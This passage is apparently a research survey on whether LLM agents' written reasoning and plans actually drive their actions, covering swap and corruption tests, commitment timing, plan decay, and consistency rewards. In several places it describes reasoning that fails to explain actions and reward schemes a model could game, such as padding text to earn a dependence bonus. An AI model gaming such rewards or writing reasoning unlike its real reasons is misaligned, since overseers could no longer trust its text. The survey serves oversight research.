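| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with meaningless text, such as dots | The content mattered, beyond the extra length |
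| Corruption | Inserts a mistake | The model used the part that is now wrong |
| Swap | Supplies reasoning written for another situation | The model follows the text over the scene |

An unchanged action is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the altered text or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that plants faulty reasoning, separates corrections the model states openly from what it calls silent correction. After a silent correction, the action may be fine, but the text no longer explains it.

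*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a misleading feature of a prompt can sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested how much answers depend on the written reasoning by truncating it, paraphrasing it and adding mistakes. Researchers have since applied such tests to agents, where a program can check each action against the state of the environment.

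### Reasoning written for the opposite situation

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, used a small file system with three log files and a report. The agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. The first message lists which files are locked. Later, background jobs flip the lock on a random file, and the agent learns which file changed but not whether it is now locked. The whole history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current state.

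The models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can run with reasoning on or off. Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file with reasoning off, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

To find out what in the reasoning helped, they took 400 saved prompts for each model and put different text before the command. The table gives the share of attempts that broke the lock rule. The prompts come from later in the runs, so the rates without reasoning are higher than those above.

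| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different run | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| An accurate table of every lock and location | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Each figure covers only 25 to 128 attempts, so small differences mean little. Still, the dots had no effect, which rules out length alone as the explanation. Surprisingly, even when they had the accurate table, both models often moved files it listed as locked, so part of their problem was choosing a suitable command from the facts.

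For the swap test, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. No later event affected that file's lock. They had the model reason about each prompt, then swapped the two pieces of reasoning. The table shows how often the model then moved the file.

| Actual state | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
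|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Unlocked | 45 | 41 |
| Locked | Locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked | 43 | 41 |

With its own reasoning, neither model ever moved the locked file. With reasoning written for an unlocked file, they moved it in 43 and 41 pairs. These counts are under half of the pairs, and in the rest the models gave some other command. The swap still had almost its largest possible effect, because the models moved the file no more often when it really was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, changing whether the file was actually locked affected whether the model moved it in at most two pairs.

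A smaller edit had much less effect. When the experimenters reversed only the explicit statements about the lock, such as "beta.log is locked", the edit changed whether the model moved the file in just one pair. In one edited trace, Qwen3.5-9B's text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent left it alone. The editing program missed some statements, including those that covered several files at once, but the gap between one pair and more than forty is too large for that to be the main reason.

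The edit suggests that the command depends mostly on the conclusion in the text. Corrupting only the premises would therefore have little effect on the command, while replacing the whole trace would almost entirely determine it. The poker results fit this too, since Haiku's decision could contradict its numbers while its action still followed its decision.

The swap test can also miss an effect. In another set of pairs, a background job had flipped the file's lock once, so the model had to work out the current state. Qwen3-8B moved a locked file on its own reasoning in 4 of 122 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 7 of 303. Swapping the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's count to 39, but Qwen3.5-9B's only to 12. Yet Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning clearly mattered, because without any it moved the locked file in 98 pairs. Its reasoning rarely led it to move the file in either version, so swapping the two texts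 changed little.

A swap is therefore informative only when the two texts call for different actions. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaces the task, keeps the rest of the context, and checks whether the agent repeats its old action. It uses only steps at which the old action breaks a requirement of the new task.

How far a model follows supplied reasoning also depends on its training. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test on 400 pairs of possible actions in ALFWorld, in which the experimenters inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% for a model trained with the paper's method. Training also raised the share of cases in which the model picked the right action from 2.25% to 50.75%. The ability to resist a wrong argument in its own text is useful in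 an agent that may read bad advice, but it also means that a reader can't simply infer the agent's action from that text.

### When the decision settles

Swapping in different text shows what effect that text would have had, but not when the model made its choice in an ordinary run. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this timing, among other questions, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They tested one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in a small grid drawn in text, where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent sees the whole grid at every step, writes its reasoning and outputs one of four moves.

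Part of the study concerns what the model represents before it acts. Okcu and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activations to estimate where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From the agent's moves they also estimated a value, g, for each state. They then measured how much the chosen action a lost compared with the best action given the estimated beliefs:

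R = max over a′ of E[ g(next state after a′) ] − E[ g(next state after a) ]

R is 0 if the agent took the best action by its own estimated values. The average of R over the states the probes considered possible fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, although the probes identified the agent's location less accurately afterwards. Reasoning therefore seemed to bring the actions closer to the estimated beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. This evidence is fairly weak because the value estimates predicted only 45% of the model's actions on new states after reasoning and 29% before it. The two sets of values also came from separate fits, so their scales may differ.

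The timing results are more direct. The researchers interrupted the model at up to 80 points in each reasoning trace and had it choose a move immediately. They defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed. Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the trace. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also find a sentence that stated the final move, and in all but one of these the preference had settled before that sentence. The median lead was 523 tokens.

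The model usually settles on a decision well before the sentence that announces it. The early reasoning probably still had a large influence on the decision, so the whole trace is probably not a justification written afterwards. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of only 0.34, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four moves. That probability averaged 0.92 over the last quarter of the trace, and the model's preferred move changed about six times before it settled.

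The term "commitment point" also suggests a more sudden shift than the data show. Every trace has one by definition, since some stretch at the end must be free of changes in preference. Okcu and colleagues describe the process as gradual. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change later.

Written reasoning could still redirect the model late in the process. In 396 cases, the experimenters combined the grid from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. Whether they transplanted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

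Another test added one sentence claiming that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time if the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The switching rates probably overstate how easily one bad sentence misleads an agent, because the model had to answer immediately after the added sentence. In an ordinary run it could have kept reasoning and perhaps noticed the mistake.

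These findings are compatible. In an undisturbed run, the model's preference and the text develop together, and the written conclusion mostly records a preference that already exists. If someone changes the text, the model's preference shifts in response. A supervisor can therefore predict the next action from the stated decision, and can often change the action by editing that decision, without learning from it why the model made that choice.

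Some researchers try to train dependence into the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) concerns a model that decides whether to intervene, and describes the reward

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where dep is 1 if completing the reasoning leads to a different decision from truncating it, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision earns 1.3 if it needed the full reasoning and 1 if it didn't. This gives the model a reason to let its text do some work, but the reward doesn't check that the stated reasons are the real ones. A model could earn the bonus by writing text that points to the wrong decision until the last sentence.

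### Plans written many steps earlier

In all of these tests, the altered text came immediately before the action. An agent usually writes its plan much earlier, so the strong effects of nearby text don't show that a plan still affects what the agent does ten steps later.

In the file-system experiments, Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 points per model where an earlier note from the agent correctly described a file as unlocked, then announced that a job had locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were in view and in 10 when they were removed. An old note can therefore influence an agent even after it has become wrong. When the model reasoned again with its notes in view, it moved the file in 21 cases.

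Keeping old reasoning in the prompt helped little when the agent also reasoned at each step. In the main eight-turn runs, it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of lock violations by 0.5 percentage points, while writing new reasoning lowered it by 20.9 points. In sixteen-turn runs, keeping old reasoning lowered the rate by 2.8 points. If plans behave like these notes, an agent that thinks before every action will depend mainly on its latest thought. That would help explain why agents nearly always act on their latest thought yet drop parts of the plans they wrote at the start.

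Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for the influence of an early plan inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-70B as a ReAct agent on 80 ALFWorld tasks and asked it for a step-by-step plan early in each run. They then fed the same run back to the model with the request and the plan removed, and compared its internal activations just before each action:

contrast = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

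Here h_with and h_without are the activations with and without the plan, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. Identical activations give a contrast of 0. The average contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. It fell similarly in a smaller Llama model.

Mehta and Datta are careful about the limits of this result, which measures activations, not behaviour. The two versions differ in length and layout as well as in the plan. In a small exploratory test on Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time. The version without the plan still contained all the agent's later thoughts and actions, which the plan had helped to shape. If the first thought after the plan was "next I'll check the fridge", the plan could keep influencing the agent through that sentence while having little direct effect.

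A plan's direct effect on a later action is how it changes that action when all the text in between stays the same. Mehta and Datta tried to isolate roughly this effect. The total effect also includes the effects of everything the plan changed along the way. To measure it, an experimenter has to change the plan and let the agent continue from there. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes doing this for single thoughts, by inserting a thought that contradicts the original and re-running the agent from that step so that later thoughts can change too. A supervisor who wants to steer an agent by editing its plan cares about the total effect.

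Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when a program deletes old messages to save space. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of ALFWorld runs with its full history and 22.0% when the program kept only the system prompt and four recent messages. When the program also kept the plan, the success rate was 20.7%. The saved results don't allow error estimates, but there is no sign that keeping the plan made up for losing the record of what the agent had seen and done.

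### Switching a priority in a supplied plan

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) comes closest to a plan swap in multi-step tool tasks. The agent did customer-service and office tasks in which it could usefully look up two pieces of information, such as hotel ratings and prices, in either order. Each task had two plans that differed only in which item to check first. A model wrote the plans beforehand, and the agent received them as instructions that stayed in its context.

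In the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up item A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. With no plan, it did so in 84.9%. The three figures give two quite different impressions of how much the plan matters:

- Switching the priority: 90.9 − 0.3 = 90.6 points
- Deleting the A-first plan: 90.9 − 84.9 = 6.0 points

Deleting the plan had little effect because the agent would mostly have chosen A anyway. The researchers call this the default trap. Across three sets of tasks and two models, switching the priority changed the first choice by 67 to 99 points, while deleting the A-first plan changed it by 6 to 24 points.

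The agent's preference for one item can be arbitrary. Reversing the list of a customer's orders cut Luna's rate of choosing A without a plan from 96.7% to 0%. Deleting the A-first plan, which had made a difference of 3.3 points, now made a difference of 100. Switching the priority had a 100-point effect with either list order.

This result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that coding agents kept reproducing a bug before patching it, even after they moved that step in the plan. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An agent loses nothing by checking prices before ratings, whereas a coding agent that patches first has to give up a routine it relies on to find the fault. A single first choice is also much easier to control than a sequence of phases.

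Plans that controlled the agent's first choice also didn't clearly improve task success. Li, Ning and Kong ran agents to the end of 40 tasks under each condition, for 1,080 runs in total. In retail, Luna succeeded in 80.0% of runs with no plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan. Across all models and tasks, the plans changed the success rate by −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points, and the differences for retail and airline tasks could have been due to chance. The main measurements stop at the first relevant lookup, so they don't show whether the plan still guided the agent's later choices.

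No published experiment seems to have replaced an agent's own complete plan in a multi-step task and followed the effect to the end. One would be fairly simple to run in ALFWorld, where a program can restart the same game many times. The experimenter could let an agent write several plans for one task, pick two that would send it to different places, such as the fridge first or the cabinet first, and start repeated runs from each. For each planned step k, the effect of the plan would be

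effect_k = P(agent does step k of plan A | plan A) − P(agent does step k of plan A | plan B)

If the value were near 1 at the first step but shrank towards 0 by the fifth, that would mean the plan affects the agent's actions only at the start of the run. Repeating the test with the agent's later thoughts deleted at each step would show whether the plan still affects actions directly or only through newer text. The experimenter would also need to put the mug in a place that comes late in both plans, because an agent that finds it early has good reason to drop the rest of its plan.

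## Whether hierarchical training makes plans a better account of behaviour

Hierarchical training could plausibly make plans better predictors of what an agent will do, because an executor has to work from each subgoal. It seems less likely to make them better explanations of why the agent does it.

### How much a subgoal tells a reader

High plan adherence doesn't make a plan informative. If the task is to clean a cup and the plan is "clean the cup", the agent can follow the plan perfectly and the reader has still learned nothing from it. A better measure is how much the subgoal reduces a reader's uncertainty about the next action:

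gain = H(A | S) − H(A | S, O)

A is the action, O is the subgoal, and S is everything the reader already knows, such as the task and what the agent has seen so far. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over the possible actions, and p(a) is the probability of each.

Suppose the planner writes one of four equally likely subgoals, and each makes a different one of four actions 90% likely, with the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining three. Without the subgoal, the four actions are equally likely and have an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the subgoal reduces this to about 0.63 bits, a gain of about 1.37 bits. The gain can never be larger than H(A | S), so even a perfectly accurate subgoal adds almost nothing when the situation already makes the next action obvious.

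The formula does not depend on when the text was written. A note written after the action, such as "opened the fridge", leaves no uncertainty about what the agent did, so it would get the highest possible score. The measure therefore makes sense only for text that the surrounding program saved before the action, and S must exclude anything that happened later.

The formula also ignores what words ordinarily mean. Suppose the planner writes "open the cabinet" half the time and "open the fridge" the other half, and the executor always opens the other door, as it might after semantic drift. The subgoal then predicts the action perfectly, for a gain of 1 bit, but anyone reading it as plain English would do worse than by guessing. A version of the measure for such a reader is

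reader's gain = E[ log₂ q(a | s, o) − log₂ q(a | s) ]

where q is the probability that the reader gave to the action the agent went on to take. If the reader gives each door 50% without the subgoal and gives the named door 90% with it, the subgoal costs the reader about 2.3 bits. A supervisor should care about this version. Neither version shows that the subgoal caused the action, which still takes a swap test.

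### An executor with nothing else to go on

The argument for hierarchical training is strongest for an executor like GLIDER's, whose prompt leaves out the task. Hu and colleagues reward the planner for progress on the task, so the subgoals it gives the executor have to be informative. Rewarding the executor for completing subgoals should also help keep them in ordinary language, because the completion check depends on what their words mean.

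The earlier example, with two equally likely doors and a planner that names the right one 90% of the time, shows how much this helps a reader. The table compares two executors. One sees only the subgoal and follows it, while the other also sees the task and always opens the right door, whatever the subgoal. Each cell gives the reader's uncertainty before and after reading the subgoal, and the gain.

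| What the reader knows | Executor that sees only the subgoal | Executor that ignores the subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | 1.00 − 0 = 1.00 bits | 1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits |
| The scene, the task and where things are kept | 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits | 0 − 0 = 0 bits |

A reader who doesn't know the task gains half a bit of information about the action even from a subgoal that doesn't influence it, because the subgoal and the action both depend on the task. Any test of informativeness should therefore give the reader the task first.

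The 0.47 bits in the lower row come from the 10% of runs in which the planner is wrong. With the executor that follows its subgoal, a reader can tell from the text that the agent is about to open the wrong door, which is when a warning is most useful. A reader of the same text would expect that mistake from the executor that ignores its subgoal, but it doesn't make it.

Restricting the input doesn't always make a model rely on its instruction, though. The robot arms in the instruction-swap tests mostly ignored a changed instruction, probably because the scene alone usually determined the action in their training data. GLIDER's task scores can't show how often its executor needed the subgoal.

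A delegated subgoal also doesn't need to include the planner's reasons. "Find apple juice and focus on it" gives the executor enough to act on. If the planner chose the juice because a similar demonstration began that way, saying so would earn no reward, and GLIDER's fine-tuning loss penalizes extra length. Hu and colleagues added this penalty because pretrained models tend to write long, redundant text that the environment can't use. The penalty is sensible for performance, but it discourages the planner from stating its reasons.

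### What HiPER's subgoals leave out

HiPER's executor, by contrast, can see the task. Peng and colleagues still argue that the two-level format should help. They say a flat ReAct agent reasons afresh at each turn, so its overall intent stays implicit and may drift, whereas a written subgoal keeps the intent steady over several turns.

They also observed that successful runs of flat agents already divide into stretches of actions, each with one aim. If these stretches exist anyway, a written subgoal can describe something real. But a reader could also infer the aims from a flat agent's actions, though only after a stretch has begun, so writing the subgoal down would mostly let the reader know the aim sooner.

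Peng and colleagues list "clear and interpretable subgoals" among their experimental findings. Their evidence is three printed runs and a plot of how often the agent switches subgoals during training. In the two ALFWorld runs, all 17 actions fit the current subgoal. The researchers chose the runs as representative examples, and even 17 matches in 17 independent turns picked at random would be compatible with a mismatch rate of up to about 16%. In the WebShop run, the T-shirt purchase didn't fit its subgoal. The switching plot shows when the model writes SWITCH, not whether its actions then fit the new subgoal.

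The printed runs give some evidence that explicit switches mark changes of aim. They contain 22 turns and eight switches, three of which are on the first turn of a run. Four of the other five come immediately after the agent has picked up, cooled or cleaned an object, where a person would also say that a new stage had begun. The fifth is the WebShop switch that reorders the same requirements. A supervisor could have skipped the subgoal on the 14 turns without a switch and missed nothing. But the KEEP penalty makes a switch a less reliable sign that the aim has changed.

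The subgoals are also rather broad. In the run where the agent has to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, the room has 36 listed places to look, including 19 cabinets and three countertops. The first subgoal is "find and cool a cup". Anyone who has read the task already expects a search for a cup, so the subgoal barely changes their guess about the first move. If they think the 22 cabinets and countertops are equally likely, they have about 4.5 bits of uncertainty both before and after reading the subgoal. The agent then visits countertop 1, countertop 3 and countertop 2, and finds the cup. It may well have preferred countertops, but the text doesn't mention this. "Check the countertops for a cup" would have cut the uncertainty to about 1.6 bits.

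"Find the mug" has the same weakness. It explains why an agent is opening doors, but not which doors it opens, in what order, or when it gives up.

HiPER's format also has no place for reasons, so a reader sees the agent's aim without an explanation. Peng and colleagues give the flat agents a ReAct prompt that tells them to reason step by step before choosing an action, which produces an explanation, though it may not be faithful. The hierarchical agent's stated aim may be more convenient for predicting its next few actions, but its record is worse for finding out why it chose countertops.

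Peng and colleagues' proof about the variance of HiPER's action advantages comes close to the measure of informativeness, but it concerns rewards and not actions. The reduction comes from subgoals and switching points that carry information about the future return beyond what the state contains. The subgoal's contribution is

E[ Var(G | s) ] − E[ Var(G | s, o) ]

which is the drop in uncertainty about the return G once the subgoal is known, with variance in place of entropy. The two quantities can come apart completely. Suppose the mug is on the table, and the agent will check either the fridge or the cabinet first, whichever the subgoal names, before finding it. Both subgoals lead to the same return, so the variance doesn't drop at all, yet the subgoal tells the reader exactly which door the agent will open. The reverse can happen too. A vague subgoal such as "finish quickly" might go with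 successful runs without revealing any particular action. Faster learning from subgoals is therefore no evidence that they describe behaviour well.

### What ordinary training does to a flat agent's text

Any advantage of hierarchical training has to be measured against flat agents, whose written reasoning also changes with training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed this change in agents that reason before each action, in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* They are a different group from the one that studied SWE-agent's plans. They used ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, and trained mainly Qwen3 models.

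At each checkpoint they obtained two actions for the same prompt, one after the model reasoned as usual and one without reasoning, which they forced by starting the model's reply at the point where the action goes. Both kinds of action became more accurate during training, at about the same pace, and the two agreed increasingly often. Reasoning first gave a consistent advantage, including on unfamiliar tasks, but the advantage did not grow.

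They then took reasoning from elsewhere that had led to a different action, cut it to various lengths, gave it to the model, and made the model act at once. Later checkpoints were more likely to stick with the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. The trend appeared on all three benchmarks and under reinforcement learning.

Some of this resistance is appropriate. The researchers picked the substitute reasoning at random, so it may mention objects that aren't in the room, and a competent agent ought to ignore such text. The result fits the earlier finding that a differently trained ALFWorld agent became better at resisting wrong arguments. But the resistance also means that an observer could predict more of the action without reading any reasoning, so H(A | S) has fallen and the text has less to add.

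Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on how attention works. When the model learns from an error on an action, the learning signal that reaches an earlier word through the attention mechanism is

∂L/∂v_i = α_i δ

where v_i is the information that word i passes on, α_i is the share of attention the model gives it, and δ is the error signal at the action. Words that get more attention get more of the correction. An agent's prompt is long, and nearly 80% of the attention at the moment of acting fell on the prompt instead of the reasoning. Training on actions would then mainly strengthen the route from prompt to action. In mathematics and medical questions, where prompts are short, agreement between the two kinds of action did not rise during training. That fits the explanation, although these tasks differ from agent tasks in many other ways.

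If the explanation is right, it favours a GLIDER-style executor, which has a short prompt, over HiPER's. But Liu and colleagues tested only flat agents, so this is an extrapolation.

To fix this, they removed the loss on the action for a random 30% of the training examples but still trained the model on the reasoning in them. With this change, the model no longer became more resistant to substituted reasoning as training went on. Performance also mostly improved. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on ALFWorld, from 0.25 to 0.27 on ScienceWorld and from 0.58 to 0.62 on BFCL. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's ALFWorld score rose from 0.44 to 0.52 on unfamiliar types of task and from 0.82 to 0.83 on familiar ones.

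The amount of masking made surprisingly little difference. Removing the loss on 10% of examples gave a score of 0.61 on ALFWorld, and removing it on 70% gave 0.60. If the gain rose steadily as pressure on the action weakened, the scores would probably differ more. The behavioural result is more convincing than this explanation of it, and suggests that an agent can be trained to depend on its text without any hierarchy.

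### Rewarding agreement between words and deeds

Other researchers reward consistency directly. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that rewarding only correct answers to multiple-choice questions about images raised accuracy but reduced agreement between the written reasoning and the final answer. Its method keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again. The reward depends on whether the two answers agree and whether they are correct. A model that chose option B out of habit will tend to fail once the right answer has moved to option D. This is closer to a swap test than most rewards are, because the reasoning stays fixed while the order of the options changes.

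*CORA* (2026) instead trains a small judge model to decide whether the reasoning supports the answer, and uses its verdict as a reward. Using the small judge preserved more answer accuracy than using GPT-4o-mini in the same role. Both methods concern single answers, so there are no later steps that could diverge from an early plan.

Among work on agents, *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest reward for following a plan. It uses one model as both planner and executor. The planner writes a numbered list of recommended actions, and after each action it may rewrite only the remaining steps. Steps already taken keep their wording, so the design rules out one kind of after-the-fact rewriting. The executor sees the plan along with all previous actions and observations.

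Training has three stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3 supplies the plans, and the executor earns reward for correct format, for the outcome of the task and for adherence. Another call to DeepSeek-V3 scores each action 2 if it fully complies with the current step, 1 if it partly complies and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The planner learns to write plans, with rewards for format, outcome and plan quality.
3. Planner and executor train together on format and outcome alone.

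The adherence reward for a Llama-3.1-8B model rose markedly in stage 1, then grew slightly through the end of training. This is mildly encouraging because the model no longer received that reward by stage 3, when training on task reward might have weakened adherence. But stage 3 lasted only one pass through the data, and the reward scores came from a language-model judge during training, not from human-checked adherence on new tasks.

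The plan-quality reward in stage 2 could raise adherence without making plans more informative. One of its three parts depends on how well the executor's actions match the planner's directions, so a planner can score well on it by writing steps that the executor would have taken anyway. A reader would then learn little from the plan that they couldn't already infer from the situation.

Stage 1 may also teach the executor less obedience than it appears to. The reward is a sum of normalised components. If adherence and outcome have equal weight, they cancel in the earlier example where the cabinet subgoal ruins the task, so the executor has no incentive to obey or disobey. Such conflicts are probably rare in stage 1, where DeepSeek-V3 generates several candidate plans and selects the best, so the executor gets little practice with bad plans.

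PilotRL improved task scores. The table compares it with reinforcement learning that rewards format and outcome without using a plan, and with supervised fine-tuning on runs guided by a stronger model's plans. Scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Base model | Fine-tuned on plan-guided runs | Reinforcement learning, no plan | PilotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.54 | 63.59 | 68.53 |
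| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.84 | 63.33 | 70.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.57 | 67.00 | 69.77 |

PilotRL differs from the flat version in having a plan, staged training and extra rewards, so its gain of 3 to 7 points can't be credited to adherence. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the stage 1 plans, judged adherence, simulated the environment during training and scored the final results, so any preference it has for a certain style of plan would affect all four steps.

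Separating the two roles to make subgoals more informative may lower performance. In the same experiments, a separately trained planner and executor scored an average of 2.7 to 4.9 points lower than the single model. The separate models had no joint training stage, which may explain some of the loss.

A reward can also compare an agent's thought with its own next action. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained an agent called Faithful-Agent to operate phone interfaces. Some of their test steps are traps, in which something hides the relevant part of the screen or the instruction no longer fits it, and the right move is to go back or stop. They saw agents whose thoughts concluded that the task should end and whose action was a click. Their reward for each step is

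r = λ · R_action + (1 − λ) · R_agreement

R_action measures how well the action matches the reference action. R_agreement uses a set of rules to score how well the thought matches the action, from 0 for a contradiction to 1 for a match. The researchers tested it with a standard reinforcement learning method and with their own modified version. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the agent chose the right action with the right details.

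| Training method | Reward | Trap steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Action only | 76.81% | 66.14% |
| Standard | Action and agreement | 78.29% | 64.36% |
| Modified | Action only | 78.58% | 66.35% |
| Modified | Action and agreement | 80.21% | 65.62% |

The agreement reward changed scores only slightly, raising them by about 1.5 points on trap steps and lowering them by 0.7 to 1.8 points on ordinary ones. The paper's headline improvement on traps, from 13.88% to 80.21%, comes mostly from fine-tuning on examples of stopping or going back, which had already raised the score to 71.20% before any agreement reward. The main results also measure whether actions were correct, and an agent can take a correct action after a thought that points to a different one, so we can't tell from them how much agreement improved.

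A model can earn this kind of reward by changing its action to fit the thought, or by writing a thought that fits the action it was already going to take. Both make the thought a better predictor of the action. Only changing the action gives the thought more control over what the agent does, and neither ensures that the stated reasons are the real ones.

*FrameThinker*, a system that answers questions about long videos by choosing which frames to inspect, takes a stricter approach. In some training runs, the model's thought settled on one range of frames but its action requested another. Ordinary outcome rewards give such a run full credit if the answer happens to be right. *FrameThinker* (2025) therefore describes a rule-based filter that checks every run for redundant steps and for agreement between thought and action, to keep flawed runs from being reinforced. An early version of the reward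 also shows why consistency rewards need to be tied to the outcome. When the model earned a bonus for taking an action whatever the result, it could learn to repeat one simple action while its reasoning became meaningless text.

Some planning rewards depend little, if at all, on the agent's actions. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), an agent splits a question into sub-questions, then reasons and searches for each one. The plan reward is the average word overlap between each item in the plan and the reasoning written for that item. Because this compares only text, an agent could score well by restating the sub-question and then searching for something else. *Plan Then Action* (2025) instead samples several solutions from the same plan and rewards the plan by the share that reach the right answer. On an easy problem, any plan would earn the full reward even if the model ignored it. Comparing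 that share with the share correct under a different plan would fix this but require more sampling.

Grading written text can also make it less informative, because training then favours whatever wording scores well. The systems here limit this problem in different ways. *Plan Before Search* gives full reward once the overlap passes a threshold, so copying the plan word for word brings no extra reward. Faithful-Agent gives vague reasoning a neutral score. If neutral means 0.5, stating a clear intent raises the expected score only when the agent acts on it more than half the time, which most agents would manage easily. PilotRL's adherence reward grades the action against the plan, not the executor's reasoning, and PilotRL drops this reward before the final stage.

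### A fair comparison with a flat agent

HiPER, GLIDER and PilotRL all compare hierarchical agents with flat ones, and all three comparisons use task scores. A comparison of their plans would need a different design. An experimenter could train a flat agent and a hierarchical agent from the same base model, save all the text each one writes before acting, and ask a separate model to predict the action k steps later, both with and without that text:

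gain_k = H(A_{t+k} | S_t) − H(A_{t+k} | S_t, O_t)

For the flat agent, O_t would be its latest thought, and for the hierarchical agent its current subgoal. The flat agent might well do better at k = 0, because agents nearly always act on the thought they have just written, and a thought can name the exact drawer. A subgoal should do better a few steps later if the executor keeps to it, because a subgoal lasts several turns and a thought covers only one action.

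Differences in skill would complicate the comparison, because an agent that solves more tasks tends to be easier to predict from the situation alone. This lowers H(A | S) and leaves less uncertainty for the text to reduce. A more skilled hierarchical agent could therefore show a smaller gain even though its behaviour is easier to predict. Reporting the gain together with H(A | S, O), the uncertainty that remains after reading the text, would show this.

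Estimating these entropies by restarting the agent from the same state also takes many runs. With four equally likely actions and four restarts, all four actions would appear only 9% of the time, so the agent would look more predictable than it is. The experimenter could avoid some of these runs by scoring the predictor's guesses with the reader's version of the gain, which needs one real action per state. Swapping the subgoal at some of the same states would then show whether an easily predicted hierarchical agent was also acting on what it wrote.
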